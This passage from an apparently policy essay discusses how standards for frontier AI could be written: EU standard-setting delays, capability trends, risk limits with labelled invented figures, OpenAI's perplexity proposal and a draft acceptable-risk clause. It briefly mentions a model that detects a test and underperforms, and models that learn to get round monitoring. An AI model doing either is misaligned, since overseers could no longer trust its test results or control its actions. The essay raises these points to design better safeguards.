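That is about 2.4%. False alarms would be more common, since a model that can break into only one system in 20 would still reach the threshold about 26% of the time. This is a concrete version of the Code's safety margin, and the committee would have to decide how many false alarms to accept. It could also run more attacks, which would reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

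An auditor can now check the targets, the logs and the count. But the draft is narrower than OpenAI's sentence. A model might do badly against office networks and well against hospital equipment, or it might detect the test and underperform. The developer may therefore use other evidence to declare the threshold reached, but not to overrule a count that meets it. The draft also adds duties that are not in OpenAI's sentence, such as letting an outsider choose the targets. A committee should discuss these as new policy.

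### The risk of freezing one company's practice

A rival could reasonably object to this draft. OpenAI chose its threshold with its own models and customers in mind, and it already has the staff and test systems to measure it. Making the threshold a standard would give OpenAI a head start and make everyone else pay for tests designed around OpenAI's concerns. The standard might also keep a bad test in use. Anthropic revised its policy several times in the first half of 2026, while ISO reviews its standards every five years, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. If a committee had copied Anthropic's thresholds in 2025, some would have been obsolete within a year.

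This is a strong argument against copying methods and numbers into the main text of a standard, but a weaker one against copying duties. Some of the recent changes improved a test, but Anthropic weakened its pause commitment. A company can weaken its own policy whenever competition makes a commitment hard to keep, and preventing that is one reason to have a standard.

The Code handles the problem by letting signatories replace many of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. The introduction to the chapter says that equal or better results by more efficient means deserve recognition. The cyberattack test could have a similar clause, provided that the developer compares the two methods on the same model and an independent assessor confirms the result before the developer switches. Without the comparison, the developer could decide for itself what counts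 as "equal or better".

Requiring "best practice" instead of a particular method would be a poor solution. The Code's glossary defines best practice by what developers of these models accept as best, so if they all tested less, the requirement could become weaker. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have a related weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that both contain clauses that let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do.

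It is safer to take a duty from several companies and to keep the numbers in an annex that the committee can revise separately. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) can help a committee find shared duties, because it matches the measures in the Code's third draft to what leading companies were already promising or doing. Rules on who decides whether to release a model are a good place to start, since ten of the twelve graded frameworks scored at least 50% on them. The cyberattack test has much less support. A committee could put the duty to test in the main text now, but it should publish the 20 targets and the two successes as a trial method until several developers have tried it.

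## Working out why standards arrive late

A committee that took up the cyberattack test today would be unlikely to publish it before mid-2028. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, repeats their figures in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so its report isn't independent confirmation. Once a standard is out, ISO normally reviews it only every five years.

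Slow procedure is the most visible cause of delay, and shorter deadlines would help with it, but they would do little about the other causes. Researchers don't agree on how to measure severe risks, a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, many experts can't afford to take part, and some disputes are about values that a technical committee has no authority to settle.

### The European timetable

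*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes in detail the six steps a harmonised standard goes through. The Commission requests the standard, experts write a draft, national standards bodies vote and comment on it (the "enquiry"), and the same bodies hold a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission assesses it before citing it in the Official Journal. If comments at the enquiry are very negative, the experts may have to rewrite large parts of the draft.

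Most of the dates below come from Pouget and colleagues and from EPRS, the European Parliament's research service. The last two come from Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | JTC 21, the joint AI committee, first meets |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by 30 April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The final AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
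| 30 April 2025 | The committee misses the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to 31 August, which the committee also misses |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The first standard, EN 18286, took almost 38 months from request to adoption. Slow procedure was only part of the reason. The Commission made its request nearly 14 months before the Act's text was final, so the experts were drafting for a law that could still change. Counted from the final text, the standard took exactly two years, which is normal for ISO. The committee also couldn't rely on ISO/IEC 42001. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office indicated this in May 2024.

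CEN and CENELEC announced that, under the emergency measures, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at the enquiry, the two organisations would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October 2026, EPRS still counted one harmonised standard, with the rest in development. EN 18286 had been about to go to enquiry when the measures were adopted, so it was probably not one of the six drafts, and its adoption is poor evidence that the small group worked faster.

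The Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to EPRS. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took another 38 months, the first standard would arrive in March 2030.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 months and a year. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 four days after the amendment's date. Companies would have had three weeks to put the standard into practice before the original August 2026 date, but Pouget and colleagues thought they needed about a year.

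According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), there were two practical reasons for the postponement. The standards were late, and so were several member states in naming the authorities and certification bodies that would enforce the rules. When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready first. But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions lobbying by American and European technology firms.

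Legislators postponed the duties because applying them without standards would have been costly and uncertain for companies. The law didn't require the delay. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could have worked from the text of the Act. Article 41 also allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" as interim guidance, although by July 2025 it had given no public sign that it would. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. She is right at least that a later date doesn't by itself produce better tests or pay for more experts.

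Developers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay. Their duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published the Code of Practice. A law can evidently take effect without formal standards if companies have a usable substitute, such as the Code.

### Causes that a faster procedure would leave in place

Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a laboratory can check it. Pouget and colleagues think the people drafting standards for the AI Act are unlikely to find comparable numbers, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists gaps in risk analysis that suggest frontier models have a similar problem. The remedy is research, because without an agreed method, a tighter deadline would only lead a committee to publish a vague clause sooner.

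Some of the missing knowledge exists only inside companies. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could speed up other developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Since Anthropic withheld this evidence from METR's readers, it is unlikely to give it to the 45 countries that participate in SC 42.

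More disclosure would help here. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture and training in 2020, and they want companies to resume sharing such findings voluntarily. They would legally require disclosure only of information about how companies manage risk.

Taking part in a standards committee takes a lot of time and money. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write their standards, and national committees usually charge a fee. One person Roberts and Ziosi interviewed estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. By then, a project on ISO's shortest schedule would be over. Another interviewee said that large companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. (The ITU's report presents this remark as a general statement about the staff of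 large technology companies.) International companies can also place employees on several national committees, and so influence several votes.

Outsiders cannot easily check how far this happens in Europe. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and asked for the experts' affiliations. The European Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

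Money for universities, small companies and civil society would make committees more balanced but could also slow them down. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers had reopened questions the others had nearly settled. A grant should therefore pay the same person to attend for the whole project.

Neither money nor research settles disputes over values. Under the American four-fifths rule, it may be a sign of discrimination if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. An employer that interviews half of its male applicants would want to interview at least 40% of the women. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to this rule would be illegal in Britain, so a single international standard could hardly satisfy both countries. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may leave out material that proves very controversial.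 The standard then comes out sooner, but it doesn't cover everything the Commission asked for. It would be better if a legislature or regulator made the choice first and the committee then wrote down how a company shows that it has complied.

### How far models can advance in the meantime

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert would take, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that this had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Over the time it takes to write a standard, that would mean:

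2^(18/7) ≈ 6-fold growth in 18 months

2^(36/7) ≈ 35-fold growth in 36 months

In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The long-run trend hardly changed, but growth in recent years had been much faster.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 6-fold | 35-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold | 330-fold |
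| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 70-fold | about 5,000-fold |

The 131-day figure is the best one to plan with, because it covers more than one or two years of releases and METR gives a confidence interval for it (107 to 161 days). Across that interval, growth over 18 months could range from 11-fold to 35-fold. The seven-month figure is rounded up from 196 days, which would give 7-fold and 48-fold growth.

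An 18-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model 18 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can score. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

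Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer.

Even if the trend holds, it affects some clauses much more than others. Suppose a committee starts work when the best models have a time horizon of one hour, and writes a test using tasks that take an expert four hours. After 18 months at the 131-day rate, the best models would have a horizon of about 18 hours and would pass nearly every task, so the test could no longer be used to compare them. A clause requiring the developer to record the model version, the date and the result would still be just as useful.

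A fixed danger threshold is in between. More models will reach it as they improve, but its purpose is to identify those models. It becomes obsolete only if the test behind it stops working or the safeguards it triggers are no longer strong enough.

### Roberts and Ziosi's argument

Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should leave the newest technical problems to others. They studied standards for fairness in large language models and interviewed 50 people, including standards writers, members of rival organisations, and users in government and business. Their argument has five main premises:

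1. Most standards for advanced AI would protect outsiders from harm. Railways need a common gauge to run at all, but an AI company can sell its product without such a standard, so adoption depends on laws, customers or reputation.
2. Traditional bodies work by consensus, which takes years. Their fast-track procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and they make capture easier because fewer people scrutinise the text.
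3. Knowledge about testing models changes faster than that. A standard for a shipping container can contain everything a manufacturer needs, but a standard for advanced AI would need more detailed specifications underneath it.
4. Technical committees are poorly placed to settle disputes over values.
5. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes have strong technical staff and can write detailed specifications faster.

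They conclude that traditional standards bodies should standardise established, or "trailing-edge", issues, mostly through process and management standards. Intermediaries such as consortia and safety institutes should handle the "leading-edge" technical work in partnership with those bodies.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was for newer organisations to replace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But companies had to agree on internet standards for their networks to connect, and they have much less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. The second was for the traditional bodies to use their faster procedures more often. Roberts and Ziosi thought this would weaken the consensus that gives a standard its authority, and that the traditional bodies would still be slower than the newer ones.

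The interviews are good evidence about how committees work, since there is little public data on who proposes, writes or adopts AI standards. They are weaker evidence for the proposed division of labour, which is the researchers' own judgement. The proposal's main weakness is in the fifth premise, because many of the intermediaries are consortia of the companies that the rules would constrain. Handing them the technical details could move the risk of capture instead of reducing it. Government institutes are more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the standards bodies appeared weak.

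Some of the traditional bodies' work is closer to the frontier. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* introduces Gealy, of SaferAI, as an editor of ISO/IEC 42119-8, the testing project that Singapore proposed. He also leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models.

### From fairness to severe risks

Roberts and Ziosi say they didn't design their case study to generalise to all areas, although they draw broader conclusions from it. They chose fairness because it was a complex but relatively mature subject in AI governance.

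The finding about slow procedure applies directly to severe risks, because ISO's schedules are the same for a standard on bias as for one on biological weapons. The premise about changing knowledge is probably even stronger for severe risks, because researchers can study thousands of biased decisions but have no record of AI catastrophes.

The premise about values applies only partly here. Countries disagree about what counts as fair treatment, but hardly any government would dispute that helping someone make a nerve agent is harmful. A committee can therefore require a test for this kind of help without first settling an ethical dispute, which would be much harder for a test of fairness. Governments may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

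Standards on bias and standards on severe risks also need different participants. People who have faced discrimination often know things about bias that developers don't. For severe risks, more of the missing knowledge is inside AI companies and security agencies, and some of it, such as the exact questions in a biological weapons test, shouldn't appear in a document that anyone can buy. This is one reason to use intermediaries, which can keep the questions confidential and publish only the duty to use them. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the standards bodies, so somebody would have to bring the developers and the standards bodies together.

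The comparison is weakest on the harm that delay can cause. A company can often correct a biased model, and a court can order compensation for the victims, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. A crude requirement to secure weights may therefore be worth having before experts agree on the best one.

The advice to concentrate on general processes also needs adapting. ISO/IEC 42001 already has general processes, but none of its clauses as written fitted the frontier checklist. A frontier standard should start with well-established but specific duties, such as naming the person who can stop a training run.

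### What to write now and what to hold back

The case for waiting is that a standard can lock in a poor method, give false confidence to people who rely on it, and let established companies write rules that suit them.

METR's test illustrates lock-in. A committee that started from the March 2025 version could have published a standard in September 2026 at the earliest. By then METR had changed the tasks, which cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. It had also corrected an error in its calculations and warned that the new test couldn't reliably measure the strongest models. METR could make these changes quickly because it didn't need the agreement of dozens of countries.

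If companies kept passing the old test, the results would create false confidence. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also worried that a certificate could soon lose its value because developers keep changing their models. In Europe, the presumption of conformity would then protect a developer who had passed an outdated test. And if large companies had the most staff on the committee that chose the test, they could well have picked one that their own models and laboratories already handled easily.

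These are strong reasons to delay detailed test methods, but not to delay everything. Laws already depend on the content of standards. The EU can enforce its duties for general-purpose models, and California expects large developers to explain how they use standards, though most of those standards don't exist. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Fist and colleagues. If nobody agrees on what such a summary should contain, each company will decide for itself.

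The Code of Practice and company frameworks already do part of the job of a formal standard, but they don't make one unnecessary. Companies can revise their own frameworks, and the Code leaves much of the detail to each signatory.

Reporting formats age slowly, and the numbers can go in an annex, as with the cyberattack test. How strong each case is depends on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Stronger case | Why |
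|---|---|---|
| Who may approve, pause or stop work | Act now | The answer doesn't depend on a particular test or ability |
| Records of versions, dates, methods and results | Act now | They remain useful when the test changes |
| The basic format of incident reports | Act now | Laws already call for reports, and most of the fields will stay the same |
| A duty to set criteria before testing | Act now | It works with any test |
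| Test tasks and numerical triggers | Wait, or try them out in an annex | Models improve and tests stop separating them |
| A particular monitoring or filtering technique | Wait | Attackers and models may learn to get round it |
| How much risk society should accept | Neither | A public authority has to make the choice |

An annex solves the problem only if somebody revises it. METR had to change or qualify its test three times between January and May 2026, so a five-year review would be far too slow, and even a yearly one might be. A committee could give each test method an expiry date. If a method expired without a replacement, the developer would still have to test, but would have to choose another method and explain to an independent assessor why it was at least as demanding.

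## Drafting a requirement on acceptable risk

A public authority has to decide how much risk society should accept. A standards committee can still write the requirement, leaving the limit blank and specifying how a developer shows that it stays within that limit.

### How other industries set limits

The American aviation regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the limit for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit specifies both the severity of the failure and its acceptable probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts it to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

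According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the British nuclear industry treats the risk that a member of the public dies as unacceptable above 10^-4 (one in 10,000) per year of a plant's operation and as "broadly acceptable" below 10^-6. Between these limits, a plant may run, but its operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

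Frontier developers use capability thresholds instead, because a model's abilities are easier to test than the likelihood of harm. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict or too lax.

### Four ways to write the limit

A capability threshold, such as breaking into two of 20 test systems, is the easiest kind of limit to check. But a threshold for hacking and one for biology may represent very different levels of risk, so a company could spend heavily on reducing the smaller risk.

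A quantitative risk limit puts both dangers on one scale. It also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the result is acceptable. And it leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so the rule doesn't become obsolete when better ones appear. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds for decisions.

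ALARP can require a developer that is already below the limit to reduce risk further, which is useful when a cheap safeguard is available. Critics call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution. An auditor would also struggle to apply "reasonably practicable", which is close to the phrases the ISO/IEC drafting manual bans.

Marginal risk is the change in risk caused by a particular release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap tools can already do, and proposes lighter checks for models well below the closed-weight frontier. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But frontier developers don't agree on a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance,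 earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as points of comparison.

A committee can combine these methods by using a risk limit to set the capability thresholds and applying a version of ALARP to risks below the limit.

### From a limit to a test score

Campos and colleagues describe how to translate a risk limit, which they call a risk tolerance, into two kinds of indicator that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous the model is, for example its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work, for example how often attackers get past them. A developer who sets any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator can work out the third.

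In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs level 3 on RAND's security scale to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that can't reach the required level must pause development. The researchers acknowledge that it is still difficult to link benchmark scores and security levels to risk in this way.

The arithmetic is simple, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 50 groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. A new model without safeguards would raise the chance to 0.3%. The expected number of additional successes is:

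50 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.10 a year

That is one extra attack every ten years. If the limit is 0.01, or one a century, the safeguards must remove at least this share of the increase:

1 − 0.01 / 0.10 = 90%

The answer depends heavily on the guesses. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the others.

| Change | Added successes a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
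| None | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5 attempts a year | 0.01 | 0% |
| 500 attempts a year | 1.00 | 99% |
| 0.2% success with the model | 0.05 | 80% |
| 1% success with the model | 0.45 | 98% |
| 0.01% success without the model | 0.145 | 93% |
| 0.2% success without the model | 0.05 | 80% |
| Limit of 0.001 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Limit of 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

Raising the safeguards' effectiveness from 90% to 99% may cut what they let through to a tenth, even though the step may look small. The number of attempts matters as much as the model's abilities. A developer knows little about that number, and intelligence agencies probably know more.

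Attackers can also try again. If a filter stops 90% of tries and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting through at least once. To keep that chance at 10%, the filter would have to stop about 99% of tries. A safeguard test should therefore count the attackers who eventually succeed, not the requests the filter blocks.

The same formula can also produce capability thresholds. With 50 attempts a year and a limit of 0.01, the best safeguards a developer can demonstrate determine how capable its model may be:

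| Share of the increase the safeguards remove | Highest acceptable chance of success per attempt with the unprotected model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 0.30% |
| 99% | 2.1% |

The first row is the one to use for an open-weight model, whose safeguards any user can remove.

Nobody can measure a 0.3% chance of a successful attack directly, so the developer needs a test score that stands for it. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to find one. The developer might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

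### Early-warning capabilities

If each company chooses its own tests, outsiders still can't compare the thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to find flaws in a program before it can attack the program through one that nobody else knows about. Pistillo wants bodies such as ISO, IEC, NIST or CEN and CENELEC to standardise the list, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among developers.

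This would improve on OpenAI's framework, which uses wording such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons that reasonable people could interpret differently. It would also give developers enough warning to prepare safeguards before the dangerous ability appeared.

However, the method works only if researchers know which abilities are necessary. A model might reach the same result using other abilities, or a skilled user might supply the missing step. The committee also can't use the list to decide how much risk is acceptable. The list would work best as a source of tests for the lower capability thresholds, in an annex that the committee can revise.

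### The moving baseline

Suppose a developer has a limit of 0.01 and releases five models in a row. Each adds 0.009 expected successes a year compared with its predecessor, so each one passes. But the total has risen by:

5 × 0.009 = 0.045

This is four and a half times the limit. If the developer had compared every model with the situation before the first release, the second model would have failed at 0.018.

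*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. It says the practice is particularly dangerous for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them. Comparing a model only with competitors' models doesn't help, since each company can use another's latest release to justify its own.

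A fixed baseline also has a drawback. A company whose model can do no more than free models can would have to count the whole increase in risk over the baseline, even though withholding its model might protect nobody. The company may be right about that, but if every developer makes the same argument, nobody is responsible for the total risk. A public authority that can see the total is in a better position than a developer to grant exceptions.

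A fixed baseline also doesn't solve the problem across companies. Five developers could each add 0.009 to it and pass. The combined increase would probably be less than 0.045, because many attackers would use the most helpful model, but it could still exceed 0.01. Campos and colleagues treat a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among its models' capabilities. An authority could divide a total among developers in the same way.

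### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. On 22 November *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, Anews reported, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman issued a statement calling for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would use perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and make the first threshold depend on whether people can monitor the model.

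Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores on OpenAI's pretraining metric are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, although Pachocki doesn't know what they will be.

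A perplexity threshold could therefore make developers stop and examine a model whose dangers nobody had thought to test for. But they couldn't learn from it what the dangers were or how likely they were to cause harm. In Campos and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has proposed a risk indicator (perplexity) and something for a control indicator to measure (monitoring), but no risk tolerance that connects them. Pachocki didn't set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't say how to measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

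Log-perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company's tokens average four characters and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80, or 0.20 per character. If another company's tokens average three characters and its model predicts the same text equally well, its log-perplexity is 0.60. If the limit were a minimum of 0.70, only the second model would break it. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold. Measuring the loss per byte of text would correct this.

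Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code, which other companies can't test their models on unless OpenAI shares it. Microsoft got permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two companies also use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. For a standard, a neutral body would have to choose the text, keep it secret so that nobody trains on it, and run the test. The text would still favour companies whose training data resembled it.

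Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. Developers could also game the measure. A commenter on Manheim's post thought they could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful abilities. Manheim replied that most other measures are easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's score on a known data set would be trivial.

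So perplexity is a poor measure of acceptable risk, but a low perplexity could be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly. Its clear advantage over training compute is that it improves when a developer learns to get more from the same number of operations. Once a neutral body can measure perplexity, a committee could add it to the compute figures that trigger testing.

### A draft clause

The draft below covers deliberate misuse. It uses the risk limit to set capability thresholds in advance, so the decision at a stage review depends on test scores.

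> **Acceptable risk**
>
> *Definitions*
>
> **Severe event:** an event caused by deliberate misuse, of a type and minimum scale listed in Annex B.
>
> **Baseline:** the expected number of severe events a year if attackers had no general-purpose AI model.
>
> **Added risk:** the expected number of severe events a year if attackers could use all the developer's models, with their safeguards in place, minus the baseline.
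>
> **Risk limit:** the highest added risk that the public authority named in Annex B accepts from one developer. If no authority has set a limit, the risk limit is the figure the developer published before training the model.
>
> **Upper estimate:** a figure that the estimator judges the added risk has a 5% chance of exceeding.
>
> *Requirements*
>
> a) Before training starts, the developer shall set capability thresholds for each type of severe event. The lowest shall be no higher than the threshold in Annex A. For each threshold, the developer shall name the test score that shows a model has reached it and the score that the model's safeguards then need.
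>
> b) The developer shall set these scores so that the upper estimate is within the risk limit for every model below the highest threshold. Once testing starts, the developer shall not make the scores less strict.
>
> c) The developer shall record the estimated number of attempts a year, the chance of success with and without its models, and the share of the increase that safeguards remove. Each figure shall have a range, a source and a named author.
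>
> d) Before release, the developer shall check these figures against a trial that compares people with and without the model, and against a test in which skilled attackers may try repeatedly to defeat the safeguards. If the results put the upper estimate above the risk limit, the developer shall make the scores stricter.
>
> e) An independent assessor shall make an upper estimate before seeing the developer's. The developer shall use the higher of the two. If the assessor reports that the evidence can't support an upper estimate, the developer shall treat the model as having reached the highest threshold.
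>
> f) The developer shall not proceed past a stage review if the model has reached the highest threshold, or has reached a lower one without the safeguard score set for it.
>
> g) If the upper estimate is more than a tenth of the risk limit, the developer shall list the further safeguards it considered, with the cost of each and the reason for rejecting it.

The rule for uncertainty makes a large difference. Return to the invented example, and suppose the estimators think that the number of attempts could be three times higher or lower than 50, with a 5% chance of a value beyond each end. They are equally unsure about the increase in success per attempt. If the two errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the upper estimate before safeguards is:

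0.10 × 3^√2 ≈ 0.47

The safeguards then have to remove about 98% of the increase instead of 90%. Multiplying the two high values would give 0.90, which is too pessimistic because both guesses are unlikely to be that far off. A developer that gathers better evidence can narrow the range and may be able to use weaker safeguards. It could also claim to be more certain than it is, so the assessor makes a separate estimate first.

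The definition of added risk counts all of a developer's models together, so several small increases can't add up unnoticed. Requirement g) turns ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) into a list that an auditor can read. A developer that rejects a cheap and effective safeguard must explain why in writing, though the requirement doesn't force it to adopt any particular safeguard.

An auditor could check the dates, the ranges, the arithmetic and the order in which the two parties made their estimates, but nobody could verify that there are 50 attempts a year. Koessler and colleagues would probably find the draft too strict, since they think that until estimates improve, risk limits should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A committee that agrees with them could start with "should" in requirement b) and change it to "shall" after several developers have tried the method.

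The draft does not cover loss of control because there is no count of attempts to start from. For now, thresholds for it would have to come from expert judgement.

### Who could set the number

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to do so through a democratically legitimate process. They are right, because the potential victims of an attack never agreed to the risk, while the developer profits from a higher limit. A standards committee isn't a good substitute, because its members don't answer to voters.

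A legislature could write the limit into law or authorise a regulator to set it after a public consultation. Whichever body sets the limit would have to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its possible harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Even OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

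National limits would be awkward, since a model developed in one country can help someone attack another country. A developer that sells the same model in several countries would have to meet the strictest of their limits, but a country where it doesn't operate would have no say.

Until an authority acts, the draft lets developers choose their own limit. Campos and colleagues support this as a temporary measure if developers consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms in other industries. A developer could still choose a very high limit, but it would have to publish the number of additional mass-casualty attacks a year that it considers acceptable, in terms that any journalist or judge could understand. Many companies would rather not publish such a number, so few are likely to adopt this clause voluntarily.

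## Drafting requirements for test reports and incident reports

Reporting rules are a good candidate for early standardisation because they require agreement only on what a developer discloses, to whom and by when. Two developers that disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree to publish how many times they ran a test. Reporting also helps with that disagreement, because any estimate of risk depends on test results and incidents that outsiders often know little about.

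A developer can describe a weak test in perfect detail, but another expert can then see from the description that the test was weak. The expert couldn't tell this from a score alone.

### What a reader of a test report needs

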